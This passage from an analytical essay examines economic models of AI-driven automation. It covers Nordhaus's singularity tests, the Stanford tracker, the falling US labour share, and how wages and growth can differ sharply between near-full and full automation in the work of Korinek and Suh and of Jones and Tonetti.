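The claim that certain changes must come first can be tested without settling what drives them. The economist William Nordhaus first circulated a set of such tests in 2015 and published them in a journal in 2021. The 2017 revision, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, almost exactly the rate of Christiano's four-year doubling.

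The tests come from a growth model with two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). Information capital improves quickly and the economy can produce more of it, whereas labour grows slowly or not at all. Growth accelerates without limit if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, but labour holds it back if the elasticity is below one. In a simulation with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages do too, although workers' share of income is tiny by then.

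Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data up to about 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Close to one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
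| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| The ratio of capital to output rises ever faster | It has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It has, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity that official statistics miss shows up in industries outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

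He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards fast-improving products, which would raise growth without causing a singularity. Across 89 categories since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity isn't near. He extended the trends in the two positive tests to estimate dates for them. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 percent. At the pace since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

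These dates deserve less confidence than the conclusion that nothing was imminent. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share rises faster as it gets larger, so extending a straight line from the slow early years puts the singularity too late. The productivity test is also strong evidence only about the next few years. In the example where AI's output triples every year, growth still looks ordinary four years before AI matches people. In that case, figures that end in 2014 would be good evidence that AI wouldn't match people before about 2018, but weak evidence about the 2030s.

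A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, made the related complaint that the method relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model. The commenter still thought that the tests counted against an early singularity, and that economic arguments of this kind, taken alone, would put the chance of one before 2100 below 50 percent.

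### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a monthly successor to these tests, the Transformation Tracker, which it describes in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). The tracker follows 12 American indicators that should eventually respond if AI causes explosive growth, including three of Nordhaus's: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

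The lab dropped two of the others because of measurement problems. Estimates of the elasticity are hard to keep up to date, and nobody regularly publishes figures for productivity missing from official statistics. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because in theory it could move either way. Early on, firms may fill data centres with chips before automation has raised output much, which pushes the ratio up. Later, each machine produces more and more, which pushes it down. If a hundred machines double their output, for example, the number of machines per unit of output halves. Nordhaus counted the ratio's slow fall as evidence against a singularity, but the lab expects automation to push the ratio down in the end. A forecaster can't use the ratio as evidence without knowing which stage the economy has reached.

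To grade the remaining indicators, the lab compares each one with what chance might have produced:

1. It converts shares to log-odds and arranges every indicator so that a rise points towards transformation.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last.
3. It simulates many artificial histories from this fit and fits the trend again to each one, to allow for errors in the original estimate.
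4. It projects each history beyond 2019 as though the trend had gone flat in 2010, with ordinary fluctuations around that level.
5. It compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the projections. At or above the 95th percentile, the evidence is "strong". From the 80th to the 95th it is "mild", and at or below the 20th it is "contradictory". Anything else is "neutral".

The reading of July 1, 2026 was as follows:

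| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity and in energy use; capital's share of the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |
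| Contradictory | None |

The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation. In the May data, seven indicators had been neutral and only three mild. Real interest rates account for the difference.

Six of the 12 indicators lean towards transformation. If all 12 were fluctuating independently around flat trends, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of six or more reaching at least the mild category. The indicators aren't independent, though, because three of the six partly measure the same development, the growing importance of software and computing equipment.

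Because the projections go flat in 2010, an indicator can be graded "strong" for continuing a rise that began long before modern AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose this so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. It is reasonable evidence against the view that the old trend had ended, but it helps much less to distinguish an approaching transformation from another decade of the same slow drift, since both predict that capital's share will keep rising. When the lab launched the tracker, it cautioned that the indicators are "not necessarily proof of impending explosive economic growth".

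Output and productivity growth would separate those two possibilities better, but so far they favor neither. Official figures published since July do little to change that. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on overall productivity is small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

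### The record-low labour share

The labour share, unlike growth, has clearly moved towards its endpoint value. In the third quarter of 2026, workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 percent of output, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the lowest level since its series began in 1947. On a broader measure, pay and benefits also fell to a low of 49.6 percent of all income generated in the United States, from a peak of about 58 percent in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

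Figures for single quarters are less precise than these decimals suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reported a record low for the previous quarter. The agency must have since revised that 52.8 upwards, because 53.0 is now the lowest level. It will publish a revised third-quarter figure on December 8.

The long decline is much larger than any such revision. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites a labour share of 63.9 percent for early 2000, so the share has fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year since then. At that pace, it would reach 20 percent around 2107, close to the date Nordhaus got a decade earlier from the capital share. It would reach zero around 2155.

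Whether it is reasonable to extrapolate the decline in labor's share depends on its causes. The Hindustan Times article lists several proposed by economists: cheaper computing, imports from countries such as China, the rise of very large and productive companies, and weaker unions. Only the first is automation. The others could keep lowering the share for years, but none would take it to zero, because even a company with great market power and no union needs workers if machines can't do the work.

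The latest part of the fall in workers' share coincides with a rise in corporate profits to a record 13.2 percent of domestic income, from an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. Some of that rise could reverse without any change in automation. Jason Draho of UBS Global Wealth Management says in the article that highly profitable technology companies such as Nvidia may face more competition in the coming years. He also expects politics to "push back" if workers' share keeps falling sharply. Volokh's political mechanism would then run in reverse, because each step would strengthen the opponents of the next.

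Draho nonetheless suspects that investors will get more of the gains from AI than workers will. If so, automation could become the main cause of a decline that other forces began. The chart would not show this change in cause, so a forecaster needs evidence about causes as well as the share itself.

### When a falling labour share does lead to zero

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, describe an economy in which the trend points to the endpoint, even without new inventions. People save and invest in machines, so the number of machines grows while the supply of human labour stays fixed. Machines become cheaper relative to wages, and firms use them for more tasks. Income grows and people save part of it, so the process repeats and labour's share of income falls gradually towards zero.

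The result depends on five conditions:

- People can accumulate machines without limit, but not human skill. Each worker has one body, and further training in any one job eventually becomes very expensive.
- Machines are technically able to do every task, even where people are still cheaper.
- Robots and other machines can make more robots without human help, at a finite cost. Ray and Mookherjee call this self-replication.
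- As people get richer, their spending doesn't keep shifting towards goods that are hard to automate.
- At least some households are patient enough to keep saving.

Self-replication is the least obvious of these. In Ray and Mookherjee's simplest example, a unit of work is what one person does, and making one robot takes at least half a unit, however many other machines are available. If a robot does only 0.4 units, replacing the human robot-makers would use up more robots than it produced, so firms never automate, growth stops, and labour keeps 50 percent of income forever. If a robot does 0.6 units, robots without human help can make more robots than they use up, and with enough saving the labour share falls to zero.

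The cutoff of 0.5 assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between machines and work in robot-making. With an elasticity of 0.3, the cutoff would be about 0.74. With an elasticity of one or above, there is no cutoff, and even very poor robots can replicate.

Wages may rise throughout the decline in the labour share. Whether they rise without limit depends on how valuable an extra person is, compared with an extra robot, in jobs where hardly any people are left. If there are always jobs in which that relative value can grow without limit, and the cost of retraining for them is bounded, every worker's wage also grows without limit. The labour share still shrinks, because capital income grows faster. If robots can replace people at some fixed rate in every job, as in the simple example, wages eventually hit a ceiling.

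Ray and Mookherjee also drop their conditions one at a time. If making robots requires human labour, robots get more expensive as wages rise, and under some further assumptions labour keeps a positive share of income. If a few consumer goods, such as live music, always require human labour, labour's long-run share is at most the share of spending that goes to those goods. Labour's share still falls to zero if customers cut their spending on those goods as prices rise.

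Changing tastes can also keep the labour share up. In one of their examples, people spread their spending over more goods as they get richer, and the number of goods made by machines is the square root of the total. Machines make 10 goods when there are 100, and 100 when there are 10,000. Automation never stops, but the automated part of spending shrinks from 10 percent to 1 percent and labour keeps its share. Someone who counted only the newly automated goods would see a steady trend towards full automation, even though the economy was moving away from it.

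A falling labour share is some evidence for Ray and Mookherjee's story, since it would follow from their conditions, but imports, market power and weaker unions can also cause it. The Stanford tracker includes a measure closer to the most important condition, self-replication. It estimates the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent, machines would in effect be making machines without paid human help. In the July reading it was flat or slightly falling. Self-replication could still be possible, because the condition concerns what machines could do at some price, and firms may still find people cheaper. But a sustained rise in this measure would be stronger evidence about the endpoint than another record low in the labour share.

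## Why nearly full automation can differ sharply from full automation

An economy where machines do 99.9 percent of tasks can have very different wages, among other things, from one where they do everything, even though the two are almost identical in some respects. So a forecaster who is certain that people's share of tasks will keep shrinking towards zero may still not know roughly what the economy will look like.

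Suppose people earn money only from tasks that machines can't do. When those tasks are 10 percent of the total, each percentage point of tasks pays $10 billion a year. At 1 percent, a percentage point pays $100 billion, and at a tenth of a percent, it pays $1 trillion. If this pattern continues, people earn $100 billion a year in total however small the share becomes, so the limit of their earnings is also $100 billion. But once no such tasks remain, they earn nothing. In general, the value a property approaches along a sequence can differ from its value in the state the sequence approaches.

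### Limits and limit states

Philosophers of physics have studied this gap because physicists often treat the huge but finite number of particles in a gas or a magnet as infinite. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximation from idealization, which this practice conflates. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For a stone falling through thin air, "its speed is proportional to the time it has been falling" is an approximation. A stone falling in a vacuum is an idealization, and the same description is exactly true of it.

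Norton uses stretched balls to show that a shape's properties may not approach those of its limit shape. Inserting an ever longer cylinder between the halves of a ball of radius 1 makes a capsule whose ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2. The limit shape, an endless cylinder, also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule. Stretching the ball evenly into an ever longer ellipsoid, like a cigar with tapering ends, gives the same limit shape, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Using the cylinder's ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a figure about 15 percent too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further wouldn't remove the error.

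The limit state may also not exist. If the ball keeps inflating, its ratio of surface to volume falls towards zero, but there is no infinitely large ball with a ratio of zero, because every point in space is a finite distance from the centre.

The capsule and the ellipsoid matter most for automation because they approach the same endpoint but differ permanently along the way. If economies can also behave this way, a forecaster who knows the endpoint still has to ask how the economy gets there.

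The stages before the limit can still be informative. In *Less is Different* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argues that behaviour which strictly belongs to the limit usually has a weaker version that appears before it, and that this weaker version is the physically real one because real systems are finite. His simplest illustration is a line on a graph that runs flat at −1, climbs through zero and then runs flat at +1. The climb gets steeper at each stage, with a slope of 10, then 100, then 1,000. Every line is unbroken, but the limit has a sudden jump. The jump looks mysterious if we record only whether each line is broken, but we can see it coming if we record the slope.

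*Less is Different* describes a magnet that behaves much like this. As an outside magnetic field reverses, the magnet's own direction flips, and the more atoms it has, the more abrupt the flip. Only an infinite magnet would flip instantaneously, but large finite ones come close. Norton agrees with this part, accepting in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* that properties such as boiling emerge "on the way to" the limit, while the number of particles is still finite.

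In the invented economy, a forecaster would get no warning of a break at full automation from total earnings. Pay per task is a better measure because it rises tenfold at each stage, which shows that people are earning more in total from fewer tasks. High and rising pay for the last human tasks is therefore an ambiguous sign. People are doing well now, but they also have more to lose if machines learn those tasks.

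### Why the last task isn't another grain of sand

The difference between automating 99.9 and 100 percent of tasks can look trivial. In the sorites paradox, one grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, which implies that even a million grains aren't a heap. Someone could similarly argue that automating one more task never transforms an economy, so automating all of them won't either. One could also argue in reverse that if full automation would transform the economy, then so would automating 99 percent of tasks, then 98 percent, and so on down to today's level.

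The heap puzzle partly applies to automation, because "transformed" is as vague as "heap". But each grain adds the same amount of sand to a heap. When every task is essential, the steps of automation have very unequal effects, and we can describe the effect of the last step without vague terms.

The task model gives the size of each step. When sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, output depends on a sum in which each task's term gets smaller as the task gets more plentiful. Each term's fraction of the sum equals the task's share of costs. Suppose tasks with a combined cost share of s become infinitely productive. Their terms vanish, and only a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Raising this to the power that turns the sum back into output gives the gain:

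new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In the shirt factory, the looms accounted for half of costs, so s is 0.5. With a sigma of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is twofold, which was the factory's ceiling. The next table covers sigma values from 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use, to 0.7.

| Cost share made infinitely productive | Sigma 0.3 | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
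| One third | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 95 percent | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | About 1,100-fold |
| 99 percent | 7.2-fold | 100-fold | About 46,000-fold |
| 99.9 percent | 19-fold | 1,000-fold | 10-million-fold |
| 100 percent | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |

In an economy with 100 tasks, each accounting for 1 percent of costs, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (sigma) of 0.3, making the first task infinitely productive raises output by 0.4 percent. After 98 tasks, doing the same for the 99th raises output by 35 percent, and doing it for the 100th removes the limit on output. So the sorites premise that one more step makes no real difference is roughly true for the first few tasks but false for the last few.

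In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth also explodes only once machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes the less absolute, practical point that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

"Unbounded" in the bottom row means that for any level of output, some cost share below 100 percent is enough to reach it. It does not mean that an economy can have infinite output. With a sigma of 0.3, a hundredfold gain requires a share of 99.998 percent. In the terms of the last subsection, whether output has a ceiling changes only at the limit, like whether the line is broken. The height of the ceiling rises before the limit, like the slope, though for a long time it rises slowly.

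In the formula, s is machines' share of costs, not their share of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, machines accounted for 42 percent of costs but 81 percent of tasks. With a sigma of 0.3, making every machine in use that year infinitely productive would have raised output by 26 percent. Mistakenly using the 81 percent task share for s would give a doubling of output.

The formula also assumes that whatever was doing the improved tasks can't help with the others. This is right if machines were already doing the improved tasks and the others need people. But if people were doing the improved tasks, they can now move to the others. Suppose people start out doing every task, machines then take over tasks that made up 95 percent of costs and do them for free, and all the workers move to the remaining 5 percent. Each remaining task now has 20 times as many workers, and output rises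 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Retraining everyone for the remaining tasks may be impossible, so the actual gain would probably fall between these two figures. Either way, there is a limit to the gain until machines can do every task.

All of this depends on sigma being below 1. If it were above 1, the last task would be just another task.

### The range of possible wages

Wages are the starkest example of how full automation can differ from the stages before it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a model in which tasks vary in complexity. Machines do tasks below a complexity threshold exactly as well as people and cannot do tasks above it at all, and the threshold rises over time. The paper then derives the factor price frontier, the set of all combinations of wages and returns on machines that are possible at a given level of automation.

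The frontier follows from competition, which drives the price of output down to what it costs to make. If machines are expensive to rent, wages must be low for firms to break even, and if machines are cheap, wages can be high. In symbols:

w = ( (A^(1−σ) − R^(1−σ) Φ) / (1 − Φ) )^(1/(1−σ))

Here w is the wage, R is what a machine earns in a year, Φ is the share of tasks machines can do, and A is the economy's overall productivity, which is also the wage people would earn if nothing were automated.

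At the bottom of the range, machines are so scarce relative to the work they could do that people work alongside them on automated tasks. An hour of a person's work is worth no more than an hour of machine time, and the wage is A. At the top, machines are abundant and the return on them is very low. Workers concentrate on the few tasks that only people can do, which account for nearly all the value. In practice, savers stop paying for new machines when the return gets too low, which limits how high wages can go.

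Korinek and Suh's simulations set sigma to 0.5 and assume that machines lose 10 percent of their value a year and that savers want a return of at least 4 percent on top of that. These values give the following range, with wages measured in multiples of what people would earn if nothing were automated.

| Tasks that machines can do | Lowest possible wage | Highest possible wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
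| 61 percent | 1 | 3 |
| 90 percent | 1 | 27 |
| 99 percent | 1 | About 2,270 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 |

The range of possible wages widens with every task that machines take over, and its upper end rises fastest just before full automation. When machines can do everything, the range collapses to a single point, because a worker is then equivalent to one more machine, however many machines there are. Korinek and Suh hold overall productivity constant here. If automated research raised it, every wage in the table would rise, including the one in the last row, but the range at 100 percent would still be a single point.

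The table doesn't imply that wages will climb to 2,270 and then crash as soon as machines can do the last task, because reaching the top of the range requires a vast number of machines. People remain scarce only if each automated task gets more machine time than each remaining task gets human time. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, this takes more than 9 units of machinery per worker. At 99 percent it takes more than 99, and at 99.9 percent more than 999.

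An economy that automates faster than it builds machines therefore reaches the bottom of the range early. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are 10 units of machinery per worker and sigma is 0.2. Wages peak when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by 85 percent and reach the bottom when machines can do 91 percent of tasks. Automating the last 9 percent changes neither wages nor output.

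A nearly fully automated economy would still develop differently from a fully automated one. Suppose automation stops at 99 percent and the stock of machines grows 18 percent a year, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's calibration. An economy that starts with 10 units of machines per worker passes 99 units after about 13 years, and from then on labor is scarce again and wages rise. Under full automation, labor would not become scarce again however many machines were added. A forecaster who sees low wages in a highly automated economy therefore can't tell whether it is fully automated or only short of machines, unless she also knows whether any tasks remain that only people can do.

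### Slow and fast approaches to the same endpoint

Wages depend on how many machines there are for the tasks that machines can do, so the pace of automation matters as well as its extent. The clearest case is asymptotic automation in which people's share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage every year. Korinek and Suh compare this percentage with how fast the number of machines grows once automation is nearly complete, which is 18 percent a year with their parameters. The outcome then depends on whether people's share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, by less than 9 percent (18 percent times 1 − σ), or by something in between.

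| People's share of tasks shrinks by | It halves about every | Wages in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 percent a year | 8 years or more | Rise as fast as output | Settles above zero |
| 9 to 18 percent a year | 4 to 8 years | Rise more slowly than output | Falls to zero |
| Over 18 percent a year | Under 4 years | Fall to the bottom of the range | Falls to zero |

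Korinek and Suh write that the labour share goes to one in the middle row, but this must be a mistake. Under their own growth rates, wages rise more slowly than output, so the share goes to zero.

The top row is surprising because workers keep a steady share of income even though machines end up doing practically everything. People are left with fewer tasks each year, but machines become plentiful fast enough that the value of the remaining human tasks rises at a matching rate. For example, if people's share of tasks halves every decade, it shrinks by about 7 percent a year. That is below the threshold, so the labour share settles at about 15 percent under Korinek and Suh's formula. All three rows lead towards the same endpoint, as the capsule and the ellipsoid do, but further automation never closes the gap between them.

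Bond and Kremens (2026) also conclude that an economy may keep its present form even as the share of its tasks that are automated approaches 100%, provided automation is slow relative to capital accumulation.

Past automation looks slow by this standard. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates, people's share of tasks in American private business fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, a decline of about 1.7 percent a year. The pace since 2000 has been almost the same. If that pace continued forever, the formula would give a long-run labour share of about 52 percent, close to today's 58 percent.

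I wouldn't put much weight on that number, and neither should a forecaster.

The formula assumes that households save 56 percent of output, the rate Korinek and Suh derive for an economy close to full automation. If equally patient households instead choose how much to save as automation proceeds, they save less, machines are scarcer, and the labour share is nearer 35 percent. When people's share of tasks halves every decade, the labour share is 9 percent instead of 15. The lower threshold stays at 9 percent, but this assumes that a machine produces half its own value in output every year. If machines in a nearly automated economy multiplied at 4 percent a year instead of 18, that threshold would be 2 percent, and the historical pace would only just pass.

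The result also requires that the stock of machines can grow without limit. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and find that the return on machines eventually falls to the lowest level savers will accept. The stock of machines then stops growing while automation continues, so labor stops being scarce in finite time, however slow the automation is.

Improving machines can undo the result too. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn from data that production generates, so they keep getting better at every task, including those that people still do. If the capital stock is fixed and tasks are hard enough to substitute for one another, people's share of tasks falls towards zero as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, a share that fell in proportion to 1/time would go from 10 percent in year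 10 to 5 percent in year 20 and 2.5 percent in year 40. This is slower in the long run than a decline at any constant percentage rate, but wages still stagnate, because the gains from better machines and the losses from having fewer tasks cancel out. If capital can accumulate, growth explodes in finite time and long-run wages still stagnate. A slow approach to full automation is therefore reassuring for workers only if machines aren't also getting better at the tasks people still do.

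Automation that finishes on a definite date is different from all of these cases. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, people start with 39 percent of tasks, and their share drops by about 2 percentage points a year until it reaches zero. This constant drop is a growing fraction of the tasks people still do. With 10 years to go, people lose a tenth of their remaining tasks in a year, and with 5 years to go they lose a fifth, which already exceeds the upper threshold of 18 percent. For the share to reach zero, the rate at which people lose their remaining tasks has to grow without limit. The growth rate of machines is limited, so automation eventually outpaces it however much households save.

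Whether all work can be automated depends partly on the tasks involved. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain has finite computing power, which suggests that there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and that improving machines will eventually pass it. They also allow that society might reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, even when machines could do them. Farboodi and colleagues give another reason why people might keep doing some tasks that machines could do, which is that computing power is more valuable elsewhere. The argument about the brain supports the view that machines will be able to do every task, but it has less bearing on whether using them for every task will be worthwhile.

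### Whether exactly 100 percent matters

Some may object that no real economy will reach 100 percent automation. On this view, somebody will always be paid to do something, so only what happens near that point matters, and the collapse when the last task is automated is a mathematical curiosity.

Much of this is right. Butterfield would say the same of magnets, and Norton complains that people often mistake descriptions of very large finite systems for descriptions of infinite ones. A forecaster who expects automation to level off at 99 percent should use the 99 percent row of the weak-link table. At a sigma of 0.3, that row gives a sevenfold gain from infinitely productive machines, so the forecaster should plan for that rather than for unbounded growth.

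Wages can vary widely near full automation, although the objection assumes that the economy behaves in one definite way there. At 99 percent automation, wages in Korinek and Suh's model can be anywhere from 1 to about 2,270. A forecaster who learns that the economy will be nearly fully automated therefore learns less about wages than one who learns that it will be fully automated, because only full automation implies a single wage.

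Small errors also matter more near the limit. If an estimate puts 99 percent of costs in tasks that machines will do for almost nothing, and it could be off by 0.9 percentage points either way, the gain at a sigma of 0.3 is anywhere from 5-fold to 19-fold. Estimates of automation are much less precise than that. For example, halving the pace of automation in Jones and Tonetti's data would lower the 2023 figure by about 17 percentage points.

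Predictions near the limit aren't automatically more realistic than the limit itself, because the models may also fail before they reach it. Butterfield notes that in all of his examples the description becomes unrealistic on the way to infinity. For instance, a model of a roulette wheel that spins ever faster eventually has the wheel moving at speeds that relativity forbids. The weak-link formula gives a hundredfold gain at 99.998 percent automation, but an economy that produced a hundred times as much might run short of energy, land or minerals, which the formula leaves out.

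An economy can be fully automated while people still do paid work, and the objection's most serious mistake is to assume otherwise. In Korinek and Suh's model, as in Restrepo's, people may still work alongside machines once machines can do everything. With 10 units of machinery per worker, people would do an eleventh of the work in a fully automated economy. A statistician who measured how the work was divided would find that machines did 91 percent of it and wrongly conclude that full automation was still some way off.

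New occupations can mislead in the same way. Korinek and Suh argue that most new jobs recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, means deciding what to ask for, putting it into words, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of this long before chatbots. If machines could do each of these tasks, the new job title wouldn't preserve a role for people.

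An economy can therefore behave as if it were fully automated while people still do some tasks. This depends on whether production would still be limited if people stopped doing those tasks, and the share of tasks they do is a poor guide to that. A better test is whether firms could switch to machines in the tasks where people are most expensive if wages rose further. If they couldn't, a weak link remains, and an economy with 99 percent of its tasks automated can still be far from behaving like a fully automated one.

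## Different endpoints with the same early path

How a nearly fully automated economy behaves depends on whether a weak link survives among the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate versions of the American economy that differ only in this respect, and in the slower of their two sets of simulations the difference does not show for about 75 years. They warn on the first page of the March 2026 version of their paper, the source of these results, that the numbers may change, and they call the simulations "inherently speculative".

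### The simulated economy

The simulations add research to the task model, with sigma set to 0.3. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve both machines and people, but machines much more, so firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

How good machines are at a task, compared with people, depends on the stock of ideas and on the task:

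machine productivity / human productivity = Q^θ × f(i)

Q is the stock of ideas, and θ measures how much more they help machines than people. Tasks run from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1), and f(i) falls as i rises. A firm automates a task once this ratio exceeds the cost of a machine divided by the cost of a worker.

Jones and Tonetti choose the shape of f to fit their task counts and the capital share between 1950 and 2023. But nobody has automated the hardest tasks yet, so the history doesn't show how f behaves for those tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore try three possibilities.

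| Case | The hardest tasks | Capital share in the end | Growth in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Machines have some ability at every task, so firms automate all of them in finite time | 100 percent | Explodes |
| Baseline | Machines' relative ability falls to zero only at the very last task, so automation is asymptotic | About 36 percent | 19 percent a year, or explodes if machines improve fast enough |
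| Incomplete automation | Machines can never do 3 percent of tasks | Zero | Falls to a low rate set by how fast people improve |

In the incomplete case, machine owners end up with none of the income even though machines do 97 percent of the tasks, just as the looms' share of income shrank in the shirt factory. In the baseline, workers keep about 64 percent of income even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

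### Two speeds of progress

Jones and Tonetti run all three cases at two speeds. At the first speed, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is their estimate for American private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. The growth and income paths of the three cases are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years".

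Even this mild acceleration depends heavily on a side assumption. The historical estimates imply that something other than machines and people, perhaps resources stuck in the wrong firms, has been lowering productivity growth by 0.6 points a year, and the simulations let this drag fade slowly. Without the fading, growth would stay near 2 percent for decades. Ideas get harder to find, so research spending has to grow 3 percent a year to keep the stock of ideas growing at 1 percent. Total output also starts out growing at 3 percent, so research spending that keeps pace with it is only about enough to hold the growth of ideas steady.

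The second speed assumes that machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people across the whole economy, as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, when income is about 2.4 times what constant growth would have produced. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

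"Infinite" means that the equations break down, because the model leaves out land and energy, which could run short. An economy with no human weak links could still have others. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), discussing Jones's work, notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that slow organisational and political change could also be a weak link.

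Current data can already help distinguish the two speeds. At the computer industry's speed, income per person should be growing by about 5 percent a year in 2026, and the American productivity figures show no such growth. Either the slower speed is closer to the truth or the fast period hasn't begun. Neither possibility is evidence about which of the three endpoints the economy is approaching.

### Increasing returns

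Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on how much extra output comes back when the economy produces a little more and spends part of it on research. Jones and Tonetti measure this with Φ (phi):

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × ( θℓ + θk × s/(1 − s) )

The first fraction is the return on research. With their values of λ = 1 and φ = −2, 1 percent more research spending eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas. The bracket is the effect of ideas on output per person, where θℓ is how much ideas improve people and θk is how much they improve machines. The capital share, s, matters because better machines help more when machines account for more of the costs. Dividing by 1 − s allows for the extra machines that higher output pays for.

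At the private-business speed, θℓ is 0.5, θk is 4.13 and s is about 0.36, so the bracket is about 2.86 and Φ is 0.95. An extra 1 percent of output leads to a further 0.95 percent, then about 0.90 percent, and so on. Because each round is smaller than the last, growth settles at a rate of Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1 percent, that rate is 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach it. At the computer industry's speed, θk is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06, so each round is about twice as large as the one before and growth explodes.

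Even so, the explosion takes about 40 years. In a simplified, one-equation version of the model, it takes 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), or 23 years. It takes longer in the full simulation because the economy has to work through its weak links first.

The Φ of 0.95 is only just below 1. It depends on μ, which measures how steeply machines' relative ability falls towards the hardest tasks, because the baseline capital share settles at 1/(μ(1 − σ)). The paper lists μ as 3.46, which would make that share 0.41 and Φ about 1.13, so growth would explode even at the slower speed. The reported results fit a μ of 3.93, the number listed for a neighbouring parameter, so the paper has probably swapped the two. If so, the slip is harmless, but a change in μ of that size is enough to turn growth that settles at 19 percent a year into growth that explodes.

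Revisions have already moved the baseline across this line. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used a sigma of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40. Growth exploded in that baseline, and income was 19 percent above trend in 2060. In the March version, growth no longer exploded, and income was 13 percent above trend in 2060. In Jones's May slides, it was 15 percent. The early path changed by only a few percent of income, while the endpoint changed from infinite income to steady growth. In both the January and March versions, the three cases looked alike for 75 years.

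### When the three cases separate

Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the capital share at any level of automation, which can be used to find where the cases diverge. The figures below use a μ of 3.93 and assume that the full-automation case raises f by as much as the incomplete case lowers it.

| Tasks automated | Capital share, incomplete | Capital share, baseline | Capital share, full |
|---|---|---|---|
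| 81 percent (2023) | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 90 percent | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 95 percent | 35% | 36% | 38% |
| 96 percent | 32% | 36% | 40% |
| 97 percent | Approaches 0% | 36% | 44% |
| 99 percent | Never reached | 36% | 76% |

The cases are practically identical until machines do more than 90 percent of tasks, and then they separate abruptly. Automation passes 95 percent around 2100 at the private-business speed, but in the late 2040s at the computer industry's speed, about a decade before income becomes infinite.

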